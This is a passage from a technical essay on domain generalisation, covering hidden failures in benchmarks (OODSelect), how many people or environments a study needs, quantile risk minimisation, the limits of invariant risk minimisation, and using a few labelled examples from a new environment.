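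Even when the test environment shifts harmfully, invariance methods can succeed only if the training environments show which correlation is unstable. Salaudeen and Koyejo added a fourth domain to Colored MNIST. When colour matched the label 70% of the time in the new domain, it was a useful guide in every domain except the reversed one, where the methods they compared still failed. When colour matched only 20% of the time, accuracy on the worst domain came much closer to the median. But such variety also makes pooled training rely less on the unstable input, as with the varied rating offsets earlier.

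The word "misspecified" is disputable. A benchmark of ordinary differences between hospitals may show a rising line because harmful shifts are rare. If so, it is a fair guide for most new hospitals, and a benchmark chosen for its harmful shifts would exaggerate the value of invariance. The criticism is strongest where even a rare failure would be serious, as in diagnosis.

### Failures hidden in averages

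Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues searched for harmful shifts inside benchmarks where, overall, models that do better in training also tend to do better in the new environment. Their method, OODSelect, looks for a subset of the new environment's records on which the models that did better in training do worse.

1. Train many different models on the training environments, and measure each one's accuracy on held-out data from them.
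2. Note which records from the new environment each model classifies correctly.
3. Give each record $j$ a weight $s_j$ between 0 and 1, and adjust the weights by gradient descent to minimise

$$\mathrm{Corr}\big(A_{\text{old}},A_{\text{new}}^{s}\big)+\lambda\Big(S-\sum_j s_j\Big)^2 .$$

4. Measure the correlation again on models that played no part in choosing the weights.

The correlation is computed across models, and $A_{\text{new}}^{s}$ is a model's accuracy on the weighted records. The second term keeps the subset close to a chosen size $S$. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset. The table shows the largest subset they found with a correlation of −0.3 or lower. The last column gives the rank correlation, which is much less sensitive to a few unusual models.

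| Dataset | Correlation on all records | Size of subset | Share of records | Correlation on subset | Rank correlation on subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays (any abnormality) | 0.85 | 55,000 | 77% | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| Civil Comments | 0.98 | 25,000 | 47% | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Camelyon (tumours), hospital 5 | 0.80 | 60,000 | 41% | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| VLCS | 0.95 | 800 | 30% | −0.33 | −0.43 |
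| Camelyon (tumours), hospital 4 | 0.99 | 35,000 | 27% | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Terra Incognita | 0.89 | 1,500 | 25% | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| PACS (sketches) | 0.81 | 250 | 6% | −0.30 | 0.35 |

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues report that using rank correlation does not change their conclusions, but the rank correlation is positive on PACS and at hospital 5. The negative correlations on the other measure there may come from a few unusual models. The evidence is stronger for the X-rays and the comments, where both measures are negative and the subsets are large.

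Random subsets of the same size kept a positive correlation in nearly all cases. For the X-rays, the share of normal images was 39% in the subset and 38% in the full set, so a general tendency to predict "abnormal" does not explain the result. In Terra Incognita, the selected images included partly hidden animals and infrared pictures, while the rejected ones looked more like the training data.

A search for failures may find some that are due to chance. Testing on new models partly addresses this, because failures that depended on the chance errors of some models would not recur in others. But the new models classified the same images, so this test does not show that more images of the same kind would give the same result.

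The size of a subset can also exaggerate the problem. Suppose that switching from a weak model to a strong one raises the chance of a correct answer by 3 percentage points on average, and that this gain is normally distributed across images with a standard deviation of 10 points. The 83% of images with the smallest gains then have an average gain of about zero. Such a subset can therefore cover most of a dataset just because the average gain is small compared with its variation. The correlation on the full dataset can still be close to 1, because it measures how regular the gain is, not how large.

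Wrong labels in the test data could also contribute. A better model is more likely to give the true answer for a mislabelled image, which then counts as an error. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues note that the images models most often got wrong usually showed a correlation near zero, and take this as a sign that their method does not simply select noisy labels. But nearly every model gets those images wrong, so accuracy on them cannot fall much further. Label errors alone could hardly account for three quarters of the X-rays.

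The subsets don't matter to a laboratory that cares about average accuracy in an environment like the test set, because the model that does better in training still does better overall. They matter to a clinic whose patients resemble the subset, but OODSelect needs the correct labels to find it, and the study does not estimate how often a real clinic would see such a mix of patients. The models also differed in architecture, pretraining and settings, and the study did not test whether invariance methods would do better on the subsets. Its firmest result is that, across models, accuracy in training can correlate positively with accuracy on a whole dataset but negatively with accuracy on a large part of it.

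### When invariance should pay

The explanations are compatible, but they predict an advantage for invariance under different conditions.

| Explanation | Invariance should pay when | It should not pay when |
|---|---|---|
| Missing causes | The new environment disturbs the proxies themselves | The change affects hidden causes that the proxies still reflect |
| Mild shifts | Unstable correlations reverse or lose most of their strength | They keep most of their strength |
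| Uninformative benchmarks | The test includes a harmful shift and the training data reveal which inputs are unstable | The shortcuts work equally well in the test environment |
| Hidden failures | The new population resembles a group on which the shortcuts fail | Only the average over a mixed population matters |

The intensive-care results fit the mild-shift explanation, since the anchor penalty helped most with creatinine at the children's hospital, which was very different. They do not rule out the missing-cause explanation, because anchor regression still uses the proxies.

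Testing on large shifts would help distinguish the first two explanations. If pooled training succeeds only because the shifts are mild, it should lose its advantage after any large shift. If it succeeds because causes are missing from the data, it should lose its advantage when a hospital changes how it measures the proxies, but keep it when the hospital admits much sicker patients whose illness the proxies still reflect.

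## How many environments are needed, and what do a few examples from the new one add?

When a laboratory compares two models for use on new people, the number of people in its data limits the precision of the comparison, however many records each person provides. Suppose that model A is more accurate than model B for some people and less accurate for others, and that the difference has a standard deviation of 4 percentage points across people. Averaged over $N$ people, the difference has a standard error of $4/\sqrt N$ points. For a 95% interval of ±1 point, the laboratory needs

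$$N=(1.96\times4)^2\approx 62$$

people. An interval of ±0.5 points takes 246 people. With nine people, as in the EEG dataset that many decoding studies share, the interval is ±2.6 points.

This calculation assumes that each person provides enough trials to measure their own difference exactly. In a two-class task where the models disagree on 16% of trials, the difference on a single trial has a standard deviation of about 40 points. With $n$ trials per person, the squared standard error is

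$$\frac{1}{N}\Big(4^2+\frac{40^2}{n}\Big).$$

The table shows three ways to collect 6,000 trials.

| People | Trials per person | 95% interval | With unlimited trials per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 600 | ±2.7 points | ±2.5 points |
| 60 | 100 | ±1.4 points | ±1.0 points |
| 600 | 10 | ±1.1 points | ±0.3 points |

Testing ten people with unlimited trials gives a less precise comparison than testing 60 people with 100 trials each. The real uncertainty can be larger, because these figures assume a known standard deviation and two fixed models. Leave-one-subject-out validation instead trains a new model for each person on largely the same data, so its scores are not fully independent.

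### Environments as draws from a population

The calculation also assumes that the people in the study are a random sample of future users. In *Domain Generalization by Marginal Transfer Learning*, Blanchard, Deshmukh and colleagues (2017) built a theory of domain generalisation on this assumption, extending their 2011 work. Their main example is flow cytometry, which measures physical and chemical properties of each cell in a blood sample. To diagnose leukaemia, a pathologist first has to separate the lymphocytes, a type of white blood cell, from the other cells, usually by drawing boundaries on scatter plots by hand. A laboratory with expert-labelled cells from past patients could train a classifier to do this for the next patient.

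Here the records are cells and the environments are patients. In the model, a patient is drawn at random from a population, and then cells are drawn at random from that patient. Blanchard and colleagues' classifier uses all of the new patient's unlabelled cells to adjust its decision about each one. In their tests on synthetic data and three real problems, it did better than pooled training.

They also bound the gap between the average training error and the expected error on a random new patient. With $N$ patients and $n$ cells from each, and with suitable kernels (functions that measure similarity), the gap is with probability $1-\delta$ at most a constant times roughly

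$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(N/\delta)}{n}}+\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{N}}.$$

As in the bound of Li, Gouk and Hospedales, only more environments (here, patients) shrink the second term.

This guarantee covers only the average error, which can be low even if the model fails for some patients. A laboratory can instead ask for what share of new people a model will fail. Suppose an error above 20% counts as a failure, and a model fails for a share $\rho$ of the population. The chance that it succeeds for all of $N$ randomly chosen people is $(1-\rho)^N$. For $\rho=10\%$, this falls below 5% at $N=29$. If a model fixed in advance succeeds for 29 randomly chosen people, the laboratory can be 95% confident that the model fails for less than 10% of the population.

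Choosing among $K$ models takes more people, because any of the $K$ could be a poor model that succeeds by luck. $N$ people are enough if $K(1-\rho)^N\le 0.05$. For the 120 EEG pipelines described earlier, that requires 74 people instead of 29. These figures don't apply if the volunteers are students and the future users are stroke patients, because the two groups come from different populations.

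### Aiming at a stated share of new environments

Quantile risk minimisation, which Eastwood and colleagues proposed as a compromise between average and worst-case risk, builds this kind of guarantee into training. For a chosen share $q$, it solves

$$\min_{f,\,t}\; t\quad\text{subject to}\quad \Pr_{e\sim Q}\big(R^e(f)\le t\big)\ge q,$$

where $Q$ is the population of environments. With $q=0.9$, it finds the predictor with the lowest risk level $t$ that 90% of new environments stay below. Setting $q=1$ gives the worst case, apart from environments with probability zero, and $q=0.5$ gives the median.

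In the reaction-time example, suppose the offsets in people's ratings are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The rating gets a weight of 0.41 when the laboratory minimises the median risk, 0.33 when it minimises the average risk, 0.21 for the 90% quantile and 0.12 for the 99% quantile. The laboratory relies less on the rating, which is the unstable input, as it tries to protect a larger share of people.

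A high quantile is hard to estimate from a few training environments because it may lie above every observed risk. So Eastwood and colleagues replace each training risk with a small bell curve and add the curves together, which gives a distribution that extends beyond the highest observed risk. If this distribution is normal, the quantile equals the mean risk plus a multiple of the standard deviation, and the multiple grows with $q$. As $q$ approaches 1, the method therefore comes to require equal risks across environments, as risk extrapolation does with a large penalty.

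Eastwood and colleagues prove that the estimated quantile approaches the true one as the number of environments and the number of records in each increase. More records per environment make the risk level $t$ more accurate, and more environments make the share $q$ more accurate. With only a few environments, $q$ still controls how cautious the predictor is, but a predictor trained with $q=0.9$ may keep its risk at or below $t$ in far fewer than 90% of new environments.

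They tested the method on identifying 182 species in photographs from wildlife cameras, with 243 cameras for training and 48 new ones for testing. The table shows the risk on the new cameras.

| Training method | Mean | Median | 90% quantile | Worst camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 1.31 | 0.76 | 2.73 | 5.25 |
| Group DRO | 1.73 | 1.65 | 3.36 | 5.54 |
| Quantile, $q=0.5$ | 1.11 | 0.68 | 2.15 | 4.11 |
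| Quantile, $q=0.9$ | 0.98 | 0.63 | 1.81 | 4.48 |
| Quantile, $q=0.99$ | 0.99 | 0.64 | 2.00 | 3.55 |

Training for the 90% quantile gave the lowest 90% quantile, and training for the 99% quantile gave the lowest worst case. Both also had a lower mean than pooled training, even though pooled training aims to minimise the mean. Eastwood and colleagues suggest that 48 cameras may be an unrepresentative sample, or that the test cameras were harder than the training ones. If the test cameras were harder, they were not drawn from the training population, and the method did well outside the conditions its theory assumes.

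On a molecular task with 44,930 training groups, pooled training had the lowest mean risk, 0.051 compared with 0.053 for $q=0.99$. The highest risk in any test group was 16.0 for pooled training and 7.2 for $q=0.99$. This difference is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because the groups contained 3.6 molecules on average and the worst group's risk may depend on one or two of them. The 90% quantile of risk, which is less sensitive to single molecules, fell only from 0.13 for pooled training to 0.11 for $q=0.99$.

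Most image benchmarks have too few environments for such comparisons. On five DomainBed datasets with four or six domains each, the method averaged 64.1% accuracy, compared with 63.3% for pooled training and 64.6% for CORAL. These averages do not measure whether the method performs well on a larger share of new domains.

### The domain shattering dimension

The calculation with 120 pipelines works for a finite list of models. A linear classifier or a neural network has infinitely many settings, so the same calculation gives no answer. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* replaces the count with the domain shattering dimension, which measures how freely a class of classifiers can succeed in some environments and fail in others.

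The definition uses an error threshold $\tau$ and a margin $\kappa$. A classifier succeeds in an environment if its error there is below $\tau-\kappa$, and fails if its error is above $\tau$. The class shatters a set of environments if, for every way of dividing the set in two, it contains a classifier that succeeds in all of the first part and fails in all of the second. The dimension $D$ is the size of the largest set that the class shatters.

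Take $\tau=30\%$, $\kappa=10$ points, and a class of four classifiers with the following errors.

| Classifier | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| B | 10% | 40% | 40% |
| C | 40% | 10% | 40% |
| D | 40% | 40% | 10% |

The class shatters persons 1 and 2, because A succeeds for both, B only for person 1, C only for person 2 and D for neither. Shattering all three people would take eight classifiers with different patterns of success, which the class does not have, so its dimension is 2. Data from person 1 alone leave both A and B as candidates, and B fails for everybody else. Data from any two of the three people leave only A, which also succeeds for the third.

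The general result assumes that at least one classifier in the class succeeds in every environment. The learner chooses the classifier with the lowest maximum error over $N$ randomly drawn training environments. With probability $1-\delta$, the share of new environments in which this classifier fails is at most of the order of

$$\frac{D\log^2 N+\log(1/\delta)}{N}.$$

The proof uses the same reasoning as the calculation for $K$ models. On any $2N$ environments, a class with dimension $D$ behaves like a finite list of about $N^{D\log N}$ classifiers, up to a constant in the exponent. The logarithm of that number replaces $\log K$.

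If we ignore constants and logarithms, limiting failures to at most 10% of new environments takes about $10D$ training environments, or 20 if $D=2$. The paper also proves that no algorithm can succeed with far fewer in general, although the proof uses a slightly larger family of environments and a stricter error threshold.

The dimension depends on how much the environments differ. If people fall into five types, and every classifier that works for one member of a type has nearly the same error for the others, then $D$ is at most 5, even for a very flexible network. Without such similarity, $D$ can grow with the complexity of the class. In general, $D$ is at most on the order of $V\log(1/\kappa)$, where the VC dimension $V$ is the largest number of records that the class can label in every possible way. A linear classifier with 95 inputs has $V=96$, so the general bound could require around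 a thousand people or more.

Group DRO also minimises the maximum error across the training environments. Its earlier guarantee covered only mixtures of those environments, but this one covers most new environments, provided they come from the same population as the training environments and the number of training environments is large compared with $D$. Pooled training has no such guarantee, because it may choose a classifier with a lower average error that fails for many people.

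The result is hard to use for planning a study because the dimension is generally difficult to compute. The result also requires a classifier that works for everyone, which may not exist if the same brain signal means "left" in one person and "right" in another.

### Why invariant risk minimisation may need so many

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for a representation on which one classifier is optimal in every training environment. It has the more ambitious aim of protecting against new environments that need not resemble the training ones. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* calculates how many training environments this takes in a simple model. The label is 1 or −1. Some inputs relate to the label in the same way in every environment, while $d_e$ others relate to it in ways that vary between environments. The learner observes a transformation of all these inputs.

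If the transformation is linear and there are more than $d_e$ training environments, the solution to the IRM problem uses only the stable inputs, apart from exceptional cases. If there are $d_e$ or fewer environments and the averages of the unstable inputs are linearly independent across them, the solution relies on unstable inputs and has a lower training error than the best invariant predictor.

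Two unstable inputs and two people are enough to show the problem. Suppose each input's average is the value below when the label is 1 and the negative of that value when the label is −1, with independent noise of variance 1.

| Person | First input | Second input | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training person 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Training person 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Possible third training person | 1 | 1 | 2 |
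| New person | 1 | −3 | −2 |

The sum of the two inputs has exactly the same relation to the label in both training people, although neither input is stable on its own. IRM therefore accepts the sum, which predicts the wrong label for the new person. Data from this third person would show that the sum is unstable, and no other combination of the two inputs is stable across all three people. Each further person rules out one more direction in the space of unstable inputs. If 250 of the 300 inputs in the earlier EEG example were unstable, the laboratory would need at least 251 people.

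If the transformation is not linear, more environments do not help in this way, because the misleading predictor described earlier has almost no penalty but behaves like one trained on the pooled data when inputs are far from the training data. In one version of the theorem with 100 unstable inputs, the misleading predictor differs from the best invariant predictor on at most about four in a million training records. Its error exceeds roughly 97% in a new environment if the averages there are far from the training ones and the unstable relations reverse strongly enough. To rule out this predictor, the training environments would have to cover nearly the whole range of possible new ones, and pooled training could then be expected to do well too.

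These results are pessimistic partly because they allow any new environment, including one that reverses every unstable relation. The nonlinear result also shows only that a bad solution with a tiny penalty exists, and training a network may not find it. However, the analysis is optimistic in assuming unlimited records from each environment, which leaves out the sampling error that Kamath and colleagues examined.

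Later work relaxes different assumptions. Analyses using quantile risk minimisation or the shattering dimension assume that new environments come from the training population, and allow failure in a small share of them. The number of environments needed then depends on how varied the population is, and it can be small even when there are many unstable inputs. But the learner has no protection against an environment unlike any in that population. Eastwood and colleagues also give conditions under which quantile risk minimisation finds the causal predictor in a linear model as $q$ approaches 1. The causal predictor must have the same risk in every environment, and the environments must vary enough to rule out every other solution, but the conditions do not require particular kinds of intervention. A third approach drops the assumption that the new environment provides no labelled data.

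### What labelled examples can add

Once the laboratory knows which person will use the model, that person's own records are direct evidence. Return to models A and B, whose accuracy difference has a standard deviation of 4 points across people and 40 points on a single trial. Suppose the average difference in the population is known and a new user provides $n$ labelled trials. If everything is normally distributed, the best estimate of the difference for this user gives the user's own trials a weight of

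$$\frac{4^2}{4^2+40^2/n}=\frac{n}{n+100}$$

and the population average the rest. With 20 trials, the weight is only one sixth. If the difference had a standard deviation of 20 points across people, it would be five sixths. A few labelled examples therefore help most when the choice of model matters a lot for the individual.

Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, derive a similar result for linear regression with many candidates. Each candidate is a subset of inputs that might be invariant, with a regression fitted to plentiful data from the training environments. The new environment supplies $n$ labelled records. The margin $\Delta$ of a candidate is the amount by which its mean squared error in the new environment exceeds that of the best candidate. If the best of $K$ candidates is close to the best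 possible linear predictor, a suitable procedure can match it once every other candidate has a margin of at least about

$$\frac{\log K}{n}.$$

With 8 candidates and 50 records, this is $\log 8/50\approx0.04$, ignoring constants and scaling the outcome so that its noise has a variance of about 1. The figure grows only with the logarithm of $K$, so even the 1,565 subsets that passed the invariance test in the education study would raise it only to 0.15.

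The division by $n$ instead of $\sqrt n$ comes from the squared error. Let $h^*$ be the best candidate and $h$ another one. On a single record, their squared errors differ by

$$(h-h^*)^2-2(Y-h^*)(h-h^*).$$

If $h^*$ is close to the best linear predictor, the average of this expression is about $\Delta$, the average of $(h-h^*)^2$. The second term is mostly noise, and its variance is about $4\sigma^2\Delta$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise in the outcome. The noise in a comparison over $n$ records therefore has a standard deviation of about $2\sigma\sqrt{\Delta/n}$, which is smaller than $\Delta$ once $\Delta>4\sigma^2/n$. Two candidates with similar errors make similar predictions, so the comparison between them is less noisy.

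This argument fails when the candidates err in opposite directions. If the outcome is pure noise around 0, one candidate always predicts 1 and the other always predicts −0.95, their errors are similar but their predictions are far apart. Choosing the better one takes many records, yet the average of the two predictions, 0.025, is much better than either. Kostin and colleagues' procedure therefore combines averaging with selection:

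1. Fit a new regression to half of the labelled records from the new environment.
2. Discard candidates whose predictions are too far from those of this regression. If none remain, use the new regression.
3. On the other half of the records, compute a weighted average of the remaining candidates that favours those with low errors.
4. Discard candidates whose predictions are too far from the average, and repeat steps 3 and 4 until no more drop out.

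The second step ensures that the result is never much worse than the guarantee for a regression trained only on the new records. For two candidates, Kostin and colleagues also prove that the required margin is unavoidable, because with fewer than about $1/\Delta$ new records, no algorithm can reliably keep its excess error below a fixed fraction of $\Delta$, even with unlimited data from the training environments. It is not known whether the factor $\log K$ is necessary for more than two candidates.

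### Eight candidates in a worked example

Kostin and colleagues illustrate the theory with a larger version of the reaction-time example. The outcome has two causes, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and two effects, $X_3$ and $X_4$, and all the noise variances are 1:

$$Y:=X_1+X_2+N_Y,\qquad X_3:=Y+N_3,\qquad X_4:=Y+N_4.$$

The two training environments differ only in the mean of $X_1$, so all eight subsets that contain $X_1$ pass the invariance test. In the new environment, the equations for $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_3$ each gain a constant $t$. The table shows each candidate's mean squared error in the new environment.

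| Inputs | $t=0$ | $t=2$ | $t=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | 2.00 | 6.00 | 18.00 |
| $X_1,X_2$ | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| $X_1,X_3$ | 0.67 | 1.11 | 2.44 |
| $X_1,X_4$ | 0.67 | 1.11 | 2.44 |
| $X_1,X_2,X_3$ | 0.50 | 1.50 | 4.50 |
| $X_1,X_2,X_4$ | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| $X_1,X_3,X_4$ | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.04 |
| All four | 0.33 | 0.78 | 2.11 |

Invariant causal prediction keeps only $X_1$, the one input common to all eight subsets, and its error grows fastest. Predicting from all the causes is safe, but adding the stable effect $X_4$ halves the error. Nothing in the training data distinguishes $X_4$ from the unstable $X_3$, because neither changed between the training environments.

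The procedure can make that distinction using labelled records from the new environment. At $t=2$, the best candidate leads the second best by 0.06, more than the 0.04 required with 50 records. With eight records the required margin is 0.26, so the procedure cannot reliably tell these two apart, although it can reject most of the others. At $t=4$, the best candidate leads by 0.5, and eight records should be enough. When the margin is too small to identify the best candidate, a close rival performs almost as well.

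In simulations with four and eight labelled records, the procedure's error was close to that of the model with all inputs when $t$ was small, and close to 0.5 when $t$ was large. At intermediate $t$, it did worse than the best invariant model, especially with four records.

### Tests on physical and biological data

Kostin and colleagues then used measurements from a light tunnel, a laboratory device with a lamp, polarising filters and light sensors. They trained on three environments with 10,000 records each, kept the subsets of predictors that passed the invariance test as candidates, and tested on an environment with a changed sensor setting. Pooled training had the highest error, followed by anchor regression and invariant causal prediction. The new procedure had a low error with few labelled records from the test environment. As the number of these records grew, it also did better than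 choosing the candidate with the lowest error on them.

A second test used photographs from the same device to predict the lamp's brightness. A pretrained network turned each photograph into 512 numbers, and the candidates were 21 linear models built on these numbers. Pooled training, IRM and group DRO produced nearly identical models with high errors in the new environment, probably because the three training environments were too similar. As labelled records from the new environment accumulated, only the new procedure moved successfully from the best candidate to a model trained on that environment. Simply choosing the candidate with the lowest error sometimes did worse than using the new records alone.

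These tests support the procedure more than they support causal invariance. The theory applies to any list of candidates, and the 21 image models were not subsets of causal inputs. In a third application, to the activity of ten genes, no subset of the nine predictor genes passed the invariance test, so Kostin and colleagues used all 512 subsets as candidates. Causal knowledge can shorten the list, but cutting it from 512 candidates to eight only divides the required margin by three.

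How many labelled examples count as "a few" also depends on the number of inputs. The theorem requires somewhat more records than inputs, however large the margins are. That is a small number for four inputs, but the EEG example has 300 inputs and would need more than 300 records. The theorem does not strictly cover the experiments, because they used a rule of thumb for the cut-offs in steps 2 and 4.

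The procedure shifts from candidates trained elsewhere to a local model as records accumulate, much like the three regimes in intensive care. But it reweights whole candidates without adjusting their coefficients, so if every candidate needed the same small correction, it would miss the gain from refitting.
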